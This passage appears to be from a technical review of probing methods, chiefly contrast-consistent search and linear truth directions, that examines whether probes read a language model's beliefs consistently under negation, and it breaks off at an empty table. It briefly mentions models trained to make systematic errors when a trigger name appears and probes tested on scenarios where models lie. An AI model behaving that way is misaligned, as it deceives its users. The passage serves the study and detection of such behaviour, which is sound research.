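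Levinstein and Herrmann reach a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds. Properties such as popular opinion are also coherent, so a probe for one of them could achieve as low a loss as a probe for truth. In their experiments with LLaMA-30B, linear CCS probes were very consistent, with losses of only 0.002 to 0.004 on simple factual sentences and their negations. But their accuracy was between 53% and 56%, so the property they detected was hardly related to truth.

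The theorems show that a function with the right scores exists, but not that a linear probe can express it, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A linear probe uses one set of weights for all questions, so it can't express every function. If the hidden states contain no suitable direction, no linear probe can match the one in the table.

This limit offers little protection when the training set is small. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. Suppose we train on 1,000 hidden states from 500 contrast pairs, and none can be written as a weighted sum of the others. Then for any 1,000 target values, some set of weights produces them exactly. If we tossed a coin to decide the verdict on each question, some linear probe would match every toss with a loss close to zero. (Centring the hidden states adds a small constraint, but any set of tosses that includes both heads and tails still works.)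 Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, note that probing datasets often have fewer examples than dimensions. Burns and colleagues' main experiments usually had more examples than dimensions, since 600 questions in nine wordings give about 10,800 hidden states.

### Random words and a character's opinion

A CCS probe can learn a feature unrelated to whether an answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of a set of film review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then trained probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. CCS and two other unsupervised methods had classified the sentiment of the original reviews well, but on the modified prompts they did no better than guessing and often separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. The CCS results depended on the probe's random initial weights, and many of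 the 50 runs separated the two words perfectly. Logistic regression trained with labels could still classify the sentiment, so the hidden states still contained that information.

In a more realistic version, Farquhar and colleagues described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may be detecting whether the word at the end of the prompt matches the word attributed to Alice, rather than tracking an opinion.

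*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains that "Banana" can mislead CCS through directions that represent a combination of two features. A direction that registered only "Banana" would give both halves of a pair the same score, because the word appears in both, and the consistency penalty rules that out. For example, a direction that combines two features could have a value of +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Every pair then has one half at +1 and the other at −1, as CCS requires. Subtracting the average of all the "positive" texts changes nothing, because half of them are at +1 and half at −1, so their average is 0.

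To fix this, Laurito and colleagues group similar pairs before centring. Within the "Banana" group, every "positive" text has a value of +1 for the distracting feature, so subtracting the group's average removes it. On Mistral-7B, this raised CCS's accuracy from 53% to 77% in the random-word test and from 56% to 77% in the test with Alice's opinion. Logistic regression reached 94% and 85% on these tests. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion distracted the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and on Mistral-7B only a few probes followed it.

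They could not reproduce another of Farquhar and colleagues' results on any of three models. In that experiment, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then also gave the wrong answer for companies. A simulated character therefore seems to mislead CCS probes much more easily on some models than on others.

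Grouping did not make the probes less sensitive to the framing of the question. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B about the same common claims with and without an introduction describing a professor who researches carefully and avoids popular myths. Even after grouping, CCS was right 65% of the time without the introduction and 76% with it. Burns and colleagues found only a small spread between wordings, perhaps because their wordings differed less in what they implied about the speaker.

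### Averages that are consistent by construction

A CCS probe's final verdicts could not contradict each other even without any training for consistency, because the combined score is the same kind of average that Imel and Qi used to repair answers. For "no", the two texts change places, so the combined scores for "yes" and "no" add up to one:

½[p(x+) + 1 − p(x−)] + ½[p(x−) + 1 − p(x+)] = 1

This holds for every probe, including one with random weights. Averaging changes the scores for the two sentences about Bokaro from 0.95 and 0.60 to 0.675 and 0.325. The probe had scored both sentences as true, but the averaged scores look perfectly coherent. Averaging can improve accuracy by removing a bias towards "true", but it also removes all information about whether the original scores were contradictory. Measuring negation consistency therefore requires the separate scores p(x+) and p(x−).

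Burns and colleagues' comparison therefore does not show that hidden states are more consistent under negation than answers. The probe's verdict on a question came from averaged scores, and the model's answer came from a choice between two words, so neither could be both "yes" and "no". A contradiction could have appeared only if the researchers had also asked the negated question, such as whether cats are not mammals.

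The same problem arises with rewording. A team at the research group EleutherAI developed VINC, a successor to CCS that also trains the probe to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same statement. They tested the probe by averaging its scores over all the paraphrases. This average is the same whichever paraphrase one starts from, so it is perfectly consistent under rewording even if the individual scores differ. Similar individual scores are also weak evidence if the paraphrases were used in training, since a probe that barely responds to anything would score them similarly too.

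Still, training for consistency might help a probe find the truth. EleutherAI tested this on models trained to answer truthfully when the prompt contains one name and to make systematic errors when it contains another. The team trained probes on easy questions with the first name, then tested whether they could identify true answers to harder questions with the second. With the best settings, the probes' AUC averaged 0.65 across all layers, compared with 0.63 for a simple mass-mean probe. Rewarding consistency across paraphrases may have helped slightly, but rewarding consistency across negations made the results worse. The team called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

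### Tests that a CCS probe can fail

New contrast pairs are a fair test if one looks at the two scores in each pair separately, because a probe that had merely memorised coin tosses would not be expected to give new pairs scores that add up to one. A probe that gives every text a score of 0.4 has a loss of 0.20, so even on new pairs, only a loss clearly below that indicates that the probe has learned something. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy on new questions but not the loss, and their plot of the probe's scores used training questions.

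Accuracy also needs a baseline other than 50%. Researchers choose the better of the two ways to assign "yes" and "no", so no probe can score below 50%, and one that is right 25% of the time scores 75%. If truth is the main remaining difference between the two halves of each pair, many random directions will partly track it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compare CCS with probes that have random weights, since only the improvement over those probes can be due to training.

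Schouten and Bloem tested more directly what the consistency penalty contributes. They trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B with both penalties and with each one alone, using five datasets on which CCS had worked well. Across the datasets, accuracy ranged from 87% to 100% with both penalties, from 81% to 100% with only the confidence penalty, and from 60% to 70% with only the consistency penalty. So the consistency penalty contributed much less to accuracy than the confidence penalty, which is meant to prevent trivial solutions.

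One explanation is that consistency is easy to achieve along directions in which the hidden states hardly vary. A probe along such a direction gives every statement a score close to 0.5, so the two scores in each contrast pair add up to about one. The confidence penalty steers the probe towards directions with large variation, and truth is often one of these because of how researchers construct the pairs.

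Burns and colleagues' own results had hinted at this. They took the difference between the two hidden states in each pair and used the direction in which these differences varied most. This reached 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues see the similarity as evidence that the consistency penalty matters little. EleutherAI, however, showed that the simpler method also rewards consistency indirectly. For two quantities A and B:

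Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

The variance of the difference is large when A and B move in opposite directions, as the scores of a statement and its negation should. So the similarity of the two methods is weaker evidence than Schouten and Bloem's experiment without the penalty.

Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to variation, so that w·h(x+) and w·h(x−) should nearly cancel compared with how much they vary across the data. Finding such directions is a standard linear algebra problem that needs no random starting point. The solution is a ranked list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the two halves of the pairs contrast along it. The top direction was about as accurate as CCS wherever CCS gave stable results. If the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs differ in one main feature. If several are large,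 there is more than one candidate for truth, and consistency can't be used to choose between them.

On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the most consistent direction (the one with the highest eigenvalue) was right only 53% of the time. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values and found that this direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, so a researcher who took it to be the model's beliefs would have been measuring sentiment. The direction with the second-highest eigenvalue was right 70% of the time.

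Adding more kinds of negation doesn't remove the ambiguity. Schouten and Bloem also used four statements about each city, naming the correct or an incorrect country, with and without "not". Three features each hold for two of the four statements: being true, naming the correct country, and containing "not". All three therefore cancel out over the set, and the method found a direction for each. The direction for truth came first and clearly separated true from false statements not used in training. But recognising it as the direction for truth required knowing which statements were true.

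Misleading features remain a problem for other methods that don't use labels. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduced datasets to test such methods under more realistic conditions, and none of the methods performed reliably.

### Consistency that CCS does not train

A stronger test checks whether the probe scores a statement and its negation consistently. The CCS loss doesn't penalize inconsistency between them, only between "Yes" and "No" after the same statement. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) ran this test on 16 models in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of opposing statements, one harmful and one safe, many of which differed only by the word "not". They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement and trained a CCS probe on the results. If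 the probe is consistent, agreeing with the safe statement should get about the same score as disagreeing with the harmful one.

One of their measures, the contradiction index, multiplies the scores for agreeing with each statement and adds the product of the scores for disagreeing:

p(safe, yes)·p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no)·p(harmful, no)

The index is 0 if the probe confidently accepts one statement and rejects the other, and 1 if it confidently accepts both. In the larger models, it changed by only 0.07 on average between pairs that differed by "not" and a mixed set that also included freely worded opposites. When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", it changed by 0.32. The probes were therefore responding to the negation and not just to an extra word. Since the loss did not require them to respond to negation, this is better evidence of consistency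 in the hidden states than anything the loss rewards directly.

The degree of consistency was less impressive. In the larger models, probes that separated safe from harmful statements at least 75% of the time had a typical index of 0.41, compared with 0.5 for a probe that scores everything 0.5. An index of 0.41 could come from perfectly opposite but weak scores of about 0.71 and 0.29, or from confident scores that contradict each other in many pairs. It is also unclear whether the probes track belief. Many of the harmful statements are insults or stereotypes about groups, so a probe could separate them from the safe ones by how offensive they are rather than by whether the model believes them.

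## Probes trained on plain statements and tested on negated ones

A probe can be trained only on sentences without the word "not", such as "Bokaro is in India". Unlike CCS, this training doesn't reward consistency, so if the probe still gives a sentence and its negation opposite scores, the consistency comes from the hidden states.

Levinstein and Herrmann ran this test on a design by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, whose probes are small neural networks instead of linear classifiers. Azaria and Mitchell had trained theirs on several topics and tested them on another, to check that the probes hadn't merely learned about one subject. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same with LLaMA-30B, reading hidden states from layers 52, 56 and 60 of its 60 layers. They used seven sets of labelled sentences, on subjects such as animals, inventions and companies. Then they negated some of the sentences about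 scientific facts and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes on the results. These are the percentages that the probes got right:

| Sentences tested | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, plain | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Facts, negated | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Facts, negated, after training on other negations | 60% | 57% | 53% |
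| Companies, plain | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Companies, negated | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Companies, negated, after training on other negations | 60% | 63% | 57% |

About half of the negated sentences are true, so guessing would get 50% right. The probes trained only on plain sentences did worse than that in five of the six tests. The word "not" still had some effect on them, though. If it had none, a probe would label each negated sentence the same as its plain version, and would be right about the negated sentence only when it was wrong about the plain one, which is about 18% of the time.

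These accuracies also limit how often the probes can have contradicted themselves. A readout contradicts itself on a pair exactly when it is right about one sentence and wrong about the other. If it is right about a share a of the plain sentences and a share n of their negations, the share of contradictory pairs is at least |a − n| and at most the smaller of a + n and 2 − a − n. For the facts at layer 56, a is 0.82 and n is 0.37, so the probe contradicted itself on between 45% and 81% of the pairs. (This assumes that its accuracy on all the plain facts also holds for the ones that Levinstein and Herrmann negated.)

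Adding negations to the training data helped only a little. For the test on negated facts, Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all seven plain sets and 550 negated sentences about companies. Accuracy rose above 50%, but only to between 53% and 60%. The seven plain sets contain about 16,000 sentences, so negations made up only about 3% of the training data. That data also included the plain version of every test sentence, with the opposite label, so a probe that had memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true would tend to label its negation true as well.

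Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain sentences but not more generally. Their experiment doesn't identify this feature.

### Being true and belonging together

Research on the geometry of hidden states has since suggested what the feature might be. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that true and false plain statements separate along one direction, while true and false negated statements separate along another. Both can be computed from averages:

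t_A = mean(true plain) − mean(false plain)

t_N = mean(true negated) − mean(false negated)

A mass-mean probe trained on plain statements finds the direction t_A, where A stands for "affirmative"; t_N is its counterpart for negated statements. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) adds the two to get a general truth direction, t_A + t_N, which separates true from false statements with or without negation. Subtracting them gives a polarity-sensitive direction, t_A − t_N, along which true statements lie on one side of false ones when plain and on the opposite side when negated.

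For statements about which country a city is in, the polarity-sensitive direction tracks whether the city and the country match, whether or not the statement is negated. It puts "Bokaro is in India", which is true, on the same side as "Bokaro is not in India", which is false, since both name the country that Bokaro is in. A plain statement of this kind is true exactly when the city and country match, so the labels fit truth and matching equally well, and a probe trained on them will use both.

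A simplified example shows what this does to a probe. Suppose that a hidden state consists of just two numbers. The first is 0.5 if the statement is true and −0.5 if it is false. The second is 1 if the city and country match and −1 if they don't. Then t_A is (1, 2) and t_N is (1, −2). A mass-mean probe trained on plain statements uses t_A as its weights, and a probe for the general direction uses the sum, (2, 0). With b set to zero, they give these scores:

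| Statement | In fact | Hidden state | Probe trained on plain statements | Probe for the general direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bokaro is in India | true | (0.5, 1) | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Bokaro is not in India | false | (−0.5, 1) | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Bokaro is in China | false | (−0.5, −1) | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Bokaro is not in China | true | (0.5, −1) | 0.18 | 0.73 |

The probe trained on plain statements classifies both plain statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly, so its AUC is 1 for plain statements and 0 for negated ones. It labels both statements about India true, with scores that add up to 1.74, and both statements about China false, with scores that add up to 0.26. The general direction classifies all four correctly, and its scores add up to 1 in each pair.

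The order reverses if the matching feature is larger than the truth feature. For a mass-mean probe, the two directions are enough to calculate this. Before the sigmoid, the average score of true negated statements minus the average score of false ones equals t_A·t_N. In the example, this is 1·1 + 2·(−2) = −3, so false negated statements score higher on average. If the second number were 0.4 and −0.4 instead of 1 and −1, the hidden states would still contain the matching feature, but the result would be 0.36 and the probe would rank negated statements correctly.

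Vicidomini measured these quantities in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with each fact written in four forms like the statements about Bokaro. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, so the two directions were partly opposed (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite). As the calculation predicts, the direction fitted on plain statements tended to rank false negated statements above true ones. On facts left out of the fitting, it had an AUC of 0.98 for plain statements and 0.08 for negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.95 for negated ones. If t_A and t_N are equally long, as in the example, this cosine means that the matching feature is about 1.6 times as large as the truth feature.

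Vicidomini had picked the layer for its performance on plain statements, so a good result on those doesn't reveal a reversal on negated ones. Looking for the most prominent direction doesn't help either. Vicidomini took pairs of true and false statements, some plain and some negated, and computed the direction in which the two members of a pair differed most, ignoring which pairs were negated. This direction was almost the same as the polarity-sensitive one (a cosine of 0.96) and was far from aligned with the general one (0.16). The result isn't independent evidence, since the matching feature dominates these differences whenever it is larger than the truth feature. But it suggests that, in this model, methods that work without labels could easily detect what belongs together instead of what is true.

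### Training on both kinds of statement

If the trouble is that truth can't be told apart from matching using plain statements alone, the remedy is to train on negated statements too. Bürger and colleagues did this with a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), which classified simple statements correctly 94% of the time. On 52 scenarios in which a model tells lies after being given some background, TTPD was right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. They found the two-direction pattern in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B.

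When a probe is trained on both plain and negated statements, the training rewards it for giving a statement and its negation opposite scores, because their labels are opposite. Consistency under negation is therefore built in for the training statements, much as it is for CCS. Consistency on facts left out of the training is better evidence about the model, because the probe can only succeed on them if the model encodes the truth of new statements in the same way. The AUC of 0.95 that Vicidomini found for the general direction is evidence of this kind.

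The direction is known to be general only across the kinds of variation that researchers have tested. In a discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether it might be a mixture of features, for example one that tracks truth in English statements and falsehood in French ones. Training a probe only on English wouldn't separate such a feature from truth, just as training one only on plain statements doesn't separate matching from truth. Bürger and colleagues replied that they couldn't rule this out. They pointed out that the direction had carried over to new topics, new types of statement and the lying scenarios, but agreed that more tests were needed.

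### The probe, the model or the layer

Bao and colleagues argue that probes succeed on negated statements when the model itself has a consistent representation of truth and fail when it doesn't, so they reject the idea that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were at fault. Bao's team tested eight models with four types of probe, including neural networks like Azaria and Mitchell's. The statements covered six topics: animals, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors and translations of Spanish words. For each topic, the team trained the probes on plain statements and tested them on the negations of the same statements.

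Probes transferred better in more capable models. Transfer failed on all six topics in both the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B. It succeeded on four topics in both versions of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six only in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions. The type of probe made little difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, which Bao and colleagues take as further evidence that the model matters more than the probe.

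Any AUC above 0.5 counted as a success, so 0.55 on all six topics would have been a perfect result. The failures may be more informative, because if the probes on Llama-2-7B had only been guessing, they should have scored above 0.5 on some topics by luck. They failed on all six, which suggests that they reversed the order of true and false statements, as the probe in the Bokaro example does.

Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, which they chose by measuring how well each layer separated true statements from false ones. They included negated statements in that measurement, so the choice of layer depended on negated statements and their labels, even though the probes never saw a negation in training. For Llama-2-7B, no layer stood out except on the Spanish translations. Because they used only one layer per model, we can't tell from their results whether weaker models lack a consistent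 representation of truth or have one in another layer.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of its main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,116 plain statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified other plain statements almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they nearly always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. In the middle layers, the probes classified negated statements well.

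The model, probe type and training statements were the same throughout, so neither the model as a whole nor the probe's design can explain the difference between complete reversal and good transfer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each direction. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. This would make sense if the model first retrieves whether a city and a country belong together and only later applies the "not". Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction pattern reflects a stage of processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

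Bao and colleagues probed the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, close to where the directions change places. Their four successes out of six may therefore depend as much on the choice of layers as on the model's abilities. Training also matters. Laubrock found that in two model families, probes ranked negated statements in reverse order before fine-tuning and in the correct order afterward.

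None of this fully explains the original failure. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last few layers of LLaMA-30B, whereas Poulis and colleagues found reversals in early layers. The last layers have to predict the next token, so they may carry less information about whether the statement is true. The choice of token could also have mattered, because Levinstein and Herrmann read the hidden state at the last word, not at the full stop. Vicidomini found that a probe at the last word can pick up which word it is, and scored slightly above chance there even before the first layer had computed anything (an average AUC of 0.534, against 0.5 at the full stop). But Levinstein and Herrmann had compared the two positions in early tests and seen little difference. A probe on the middle layers of LLaMA-30B would help explain the failure, but none of the later studies trained one.

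Tests with other logical words are easier to pass. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single plain statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and". Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain and negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B and got AUCs above 0.5 on every topic for both "and" and "or". Because "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany" contains no negation, a probe that tracked only whether cities and countries match could classify it correctly. A good result therefore doesn't show that the probe tracks truth.

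Probes have more trouble with statements that involve counting. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. With two cities, the probes did almost perfectly, perhaps because one can check each city separately. With three, performance dropped sharply. With five, even a probe trained on such statements reached an AUC of only about 0.75. For statements like these, a linear probe finds much less information in the hidden states about whether the statement is true, whatever the model answers.

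### Statements the model knows nothing about

All these tests assume that a statement is either true or false and that the model has some basis for telling which. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to this. They added a third category, statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and tested 16 models on true, false and invented statements in plain and negated form. A probe with only two options has to classify the Staakess statement as true or false, and often does so with confidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead trained three probes, each separating one category from the other two, and combined them into a single readout with three probabilities.

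They report that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically, and that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites. A third category of statements can produce this result by itself, even if truth and falsehood are symmetrical in statements the model knows about. Suppose that the average hidden states are (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, 1) for invented ones. True and false are then exact opposites. But if one subtracts the average of the other two categories from each, the direction for "true" is (1.5, −0.5) and the direction for "false" is (−1.5, −0.5). These aren't opposites, because subtracting the invented statements shifts both directions by (0, −0.5).

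The third category raises a problem for measuring negation consistency. A readout might give "Staakess is in Marbate" a 10% chance of being true, 10% false and 80% neither, and give its negation the same values. The two probabilities of being true add up to 0.2, which is 0.8 short of 1, yet the values don't contradict each other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe them as the support that the model's knowledge gives a statement, and that support can be low for both a statement and its negation.

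A defender of the usual measure could reply that support differs from belief. Someone with no idea whether a coin landed heads should give heads and tails 0.5 each, not 0.1. A statement about a real but unfamiliar city must be either true or false, so the reply works there. It is less convincing for a city that doesn't exist, because people may disagree about whether the negated statement is true or has no truth value.

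The same issue affects the models' answers. When Qwen3.8-27B said no to both a statement and its negation in Li and colleagues' test, it may sometimes have lacked grounds for either. That can't fully explain its misses, since they were almost as large when it was confident. But a comparison between probes and answers would be cleaner if it left out statements the model knows nothing about. Otherwise a two-option probe might look more consistent than the answers only because it can't reject both options as unfounded.

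A score of 0.5 from an ordinary probe is also ambiguous. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that it could mean the model is uncertain, or that the probe can't detect what the model has encoded.

### Contradictions counted pair by pair

None of these studies reports both how often a probe contradicts itself and how often the model's answers do on the same pairs of statements. They report accuracy or AUC, mostly for plain and negated statements separately. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compare common probes with direct questions and find that the probes are sometimes less accurate, but that doesn't show whether the probes or the model's answers are more consistent.

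Comparing a probe with P(True) would need some care, because a probe usually reads a bare statement while P(True) requires a question. Poulis and colleagues found that adding an instruction such as "Is the following correct?" changed the hidden states enough that probes trained on them pointed in quite different directions from those trained on bare statements. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. On plain and negated statements about cities, probes trained without the instruction still worked at most layers when it was added, but did poorly at a few. If a probe on bare statements were more consistent than P(True), the added question might account for part of the difference.

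A readout that is very accurate on both plain and negated statements can't often label a statement and its negation both true or both false. If TTPD's 94% accuracy held equally for statements and their negations, this could happen on at most 12% of pairs. The same limit would apply to a model's answers if they were equally accurate. So for simple facts that the probe and the answers both get right, a low contradiction rate only reflects their accuracy.

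Consistency could tell us more when we look at errors. If a model believes Bokaro is in China, a readout of its beliefs should classify "Bokaro is in China" as true and "Bokaro is not in China" as false. Both verdicts would be wrong but consistent with each other. If a probe's errors came in such pairs more often than the errors in the model's answers did, that would be good evidence of more consistent beliefs, provided the probe had not been trained on both statements in those pairs.

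## A model that answers yes to everything

Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered YES to all of them, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A linear probe on its hidden states distinguished the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964, but a probe doesn't need to be very good to look more consistent than a model that always answers YES.

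Villuri and colleagues traced most of the failure to a single threshold at which the model switches from NO to YES, even though the model appears to have a steady view that it never expresses. The threshold can be corrected without a probe.

### The task and the foils

The arguments came from a dataset in *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 wrote 30 chains of deduction, each 8 to 16 steps long, and restated each chain in 20 topics such as weather and sport, giving 600 arguments with only 30 logical structures.

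Villuri and colleagues showed the model the premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, which differs from the true conclusion by a single change of meaning and does not follow from the premises. In 527 of the 600 foils, the change reversed the polarity of the claim. Another 46 named the wrong thing, and 27 swapped two parts of the sentence. For example, if the true conclusion were that the application builds and the module passes its tests, the swapped foil would be that the module builds and the application passes.

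A language model wrote these foils, so they might share a recognizable style. Villuri and colleagues therefore made 503 more with fixed rules, 329 of them by negating the main clause of the conclusion. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of those too, and reversing the order of the two answer options did not change its answers.

### What the probe detected

The 40 questions that share a logical structure resemble each other, so a probe could do well by recognising the structure. To prevent this, Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, and chose layer 18 every time. The AUC was at least 0.90 on every structure. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly.

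Simple features of the text don't explain this. Word overlap between conclusion and premises gave an AUC of 0.759, and a probe on a separate text-encoding model reached 0.642. But a foil may also sound odd on its own. Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, which made it impossible to tell whether a conclusion followed from them. Probes still reached an AUC of 0.817, and 0.933 for negated conclusions. So on the pairs that matter most for negation consistency, the probe may largely detect that the negated sentence is implausible.

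The best evidence that the hidden states contain a logical verdict comes from 46 foils that keep the same words but swap who does what to whom. On these foils, probes reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

### From the hidden state to the answer

If the model may only choose between YES and NO, it answers YES whenever the logit margin (here the score for YES minus the score for NO) is above zero. Villuri and colleagues found that the margin ranked valid conclusions above foils with an AUC of 0.887. The model's own output therefore distinguished the two fairly well without any training on labels, and the information was lost only when the model converted the margin to a YES or NO.

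It disappeared because all 1,200 margins were positive. Their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the foils with the lowest margins got a YES. For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and its negation 2.5, their probabilities of YES, relative to NO, are 0.97 and 0.92. The valid conclusion correctly gets the higher probability, but the two add up to 1.89, and the model accepts both.

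Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the 30th, as they had done with the probe. It came out at about 2.93, which means answering YES only if its relative probability exceeds 0.95. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. In the example, subtracting 2.93 from both margins changes the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.39, which add up to 1.01. (The sum is so close to one partly because both probabilities are now near 0.5.)

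The correction doesn't need labels if we know that half of the conclusions are valid. Setting the threshold at the median margin, so that half of the model's answers are YES, also gave 81.0%.

No threshold could have done much better. The two classes had a d' of 1.72 along the model's own readout direction, which allows an accuracy of at most about 80% if both follow normal curves of equal width. Along the probe's direction, d' was 2.28. The model's readout direction was therefore somewhat worse than the probe's, but this made much less difference than the threshold.

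Users can also move the threshold by putting worked examples in the prompt. With four examples, the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC hardly changed (0.880 before and 0.893 after, on the 28 structures that supplied no examples). The examples changed the ranking a little (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.79), but they mainly lowered all the margins.

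The wording of the prompt also moves the margins. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with three phrasings of the question, several pairs of answer words and both orders of the options. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had a relevant meaning, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The AUC varied much less than accuracy did. For Qwen3-4B, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 10.7 points, and fitting a separate threshold for each prompt reduced it to 2.2.

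A model can therefore fail a paraphrase test even though it ranks the statements in nearly the same order, because the new wording shifts every margin by a similar amount. Fitting a separate threshold for each wording removes these shifts, but it also builds in some consistency. Centring the hidden states separately for each wording likewise builds some consistency into CCS.

### How many contradictions the threshold explains

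Villuri and colleagues don't count contradictory pairs, but their results allow some inferences about them. With the original threshold, Qwen3-0.6B accepted both conclusions in all 600 pairs, although only one conclusion in each pair follows from the premises. It also accepted all 329 negated conclusions that the rules had produced, along with the originals.

As with TTPD, accuracy limits how many contradictions are possible. The corrected answers are right on 81% of the conclusions, so they can contradict themselves on at most 38% of the pairs. Moving the threshold therefore removed at least 62% of the contradictions. The probe's accuracy is 89.8%, so its limit is about 20%. The probe may still be more consistent than the corrected answers, but the difference is far smaller than the one between the probe and the original answers.

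Even these reductions overstate what the readouts detect. If a readout scored conclusions at random and had its threshold in the middle of its scores, a conclusion and its negation would fall on the same side about half the time. Centring the threshold would therefore reduce contradictions from 100% to about 50%, even if the readout carried no information about logic. Training centres the probe's threshold automatically, because it fits the offset b to equal numbers of valid and invalid conclusions. Only a contradiction rate well below 50% is evidence that a readout distinguishes a conclusion from its negation.

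When Villuri and colleagues negated the question instead of the conclusion, asking whether the conclusion did *not* follow, accuracy fell to 38%. The model said NO only 40 times, and 32 of those answers were wrong because they were about foils, for which the correct answer was now YES. These figures fit a test of 200 questions, in which case the model would have answered YES to both the plain and the negated question 160 times.

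In the 32 cases, the model said that a foil followed and denied that it didn't follow. It more likely gave these answers because it mostly ignored the negation in the question than because it had consistent mistaken beliefs. Foils have lower margins than valid conclusions, so if all the margins drop a little, foils are the first to get a NO.

If that is right, moving the threshold would not make the model consistent here, because it would still say YES to both questions about most valid conclusions and NO to both questions about most foils. A better threshold can therefore fix contradictions between a conclusion and its negation, but not those between a question and its negation.

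Probes can have this problem too. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters whether a proposed answer was correct, and trained a probe on the last layer. When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect* instead, the probe's AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.650, about the same as the 0.665 for the models' own verdicts. A probe halfway through the layers reached 0.786 for the plain question and 0.783 for the negated one. Whether the probe looks more consistent than the models' verdicts therefore depends on the layer.

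Jang and colleagues also repaired the last-layer probe. They identified the directions in which hidden states change when the instruction changes, removed them from the probe's weights, and got an AUC of 0.802 on the negated question. The procedure makes the probe less sensitive to instructions by design, but they found those directions without using the negated question about correctness, so the design did not guarantee success on it.

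### A fair comparison

Being fitted to labelled statements gave the probe a large advantage here. For each test, it learned from 1,160 labelled examples of the task, while the model answered without seeing any. The probe's adaptation to the task could therefore explain a gap between them by itself.

The logit margin is a better baseline because it uses the model's own weights. Its AUC measures how well the output already ranks the statements. For accuracy and consistency, researchers should compare the probe with answers whose threshold they fitted on the same training examples. If the probe clearly beats both baselines, that is evidence that the hidden states contain information the output doesn't.

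By this standard, the probe's advantage nearly vanishes in larger models:

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
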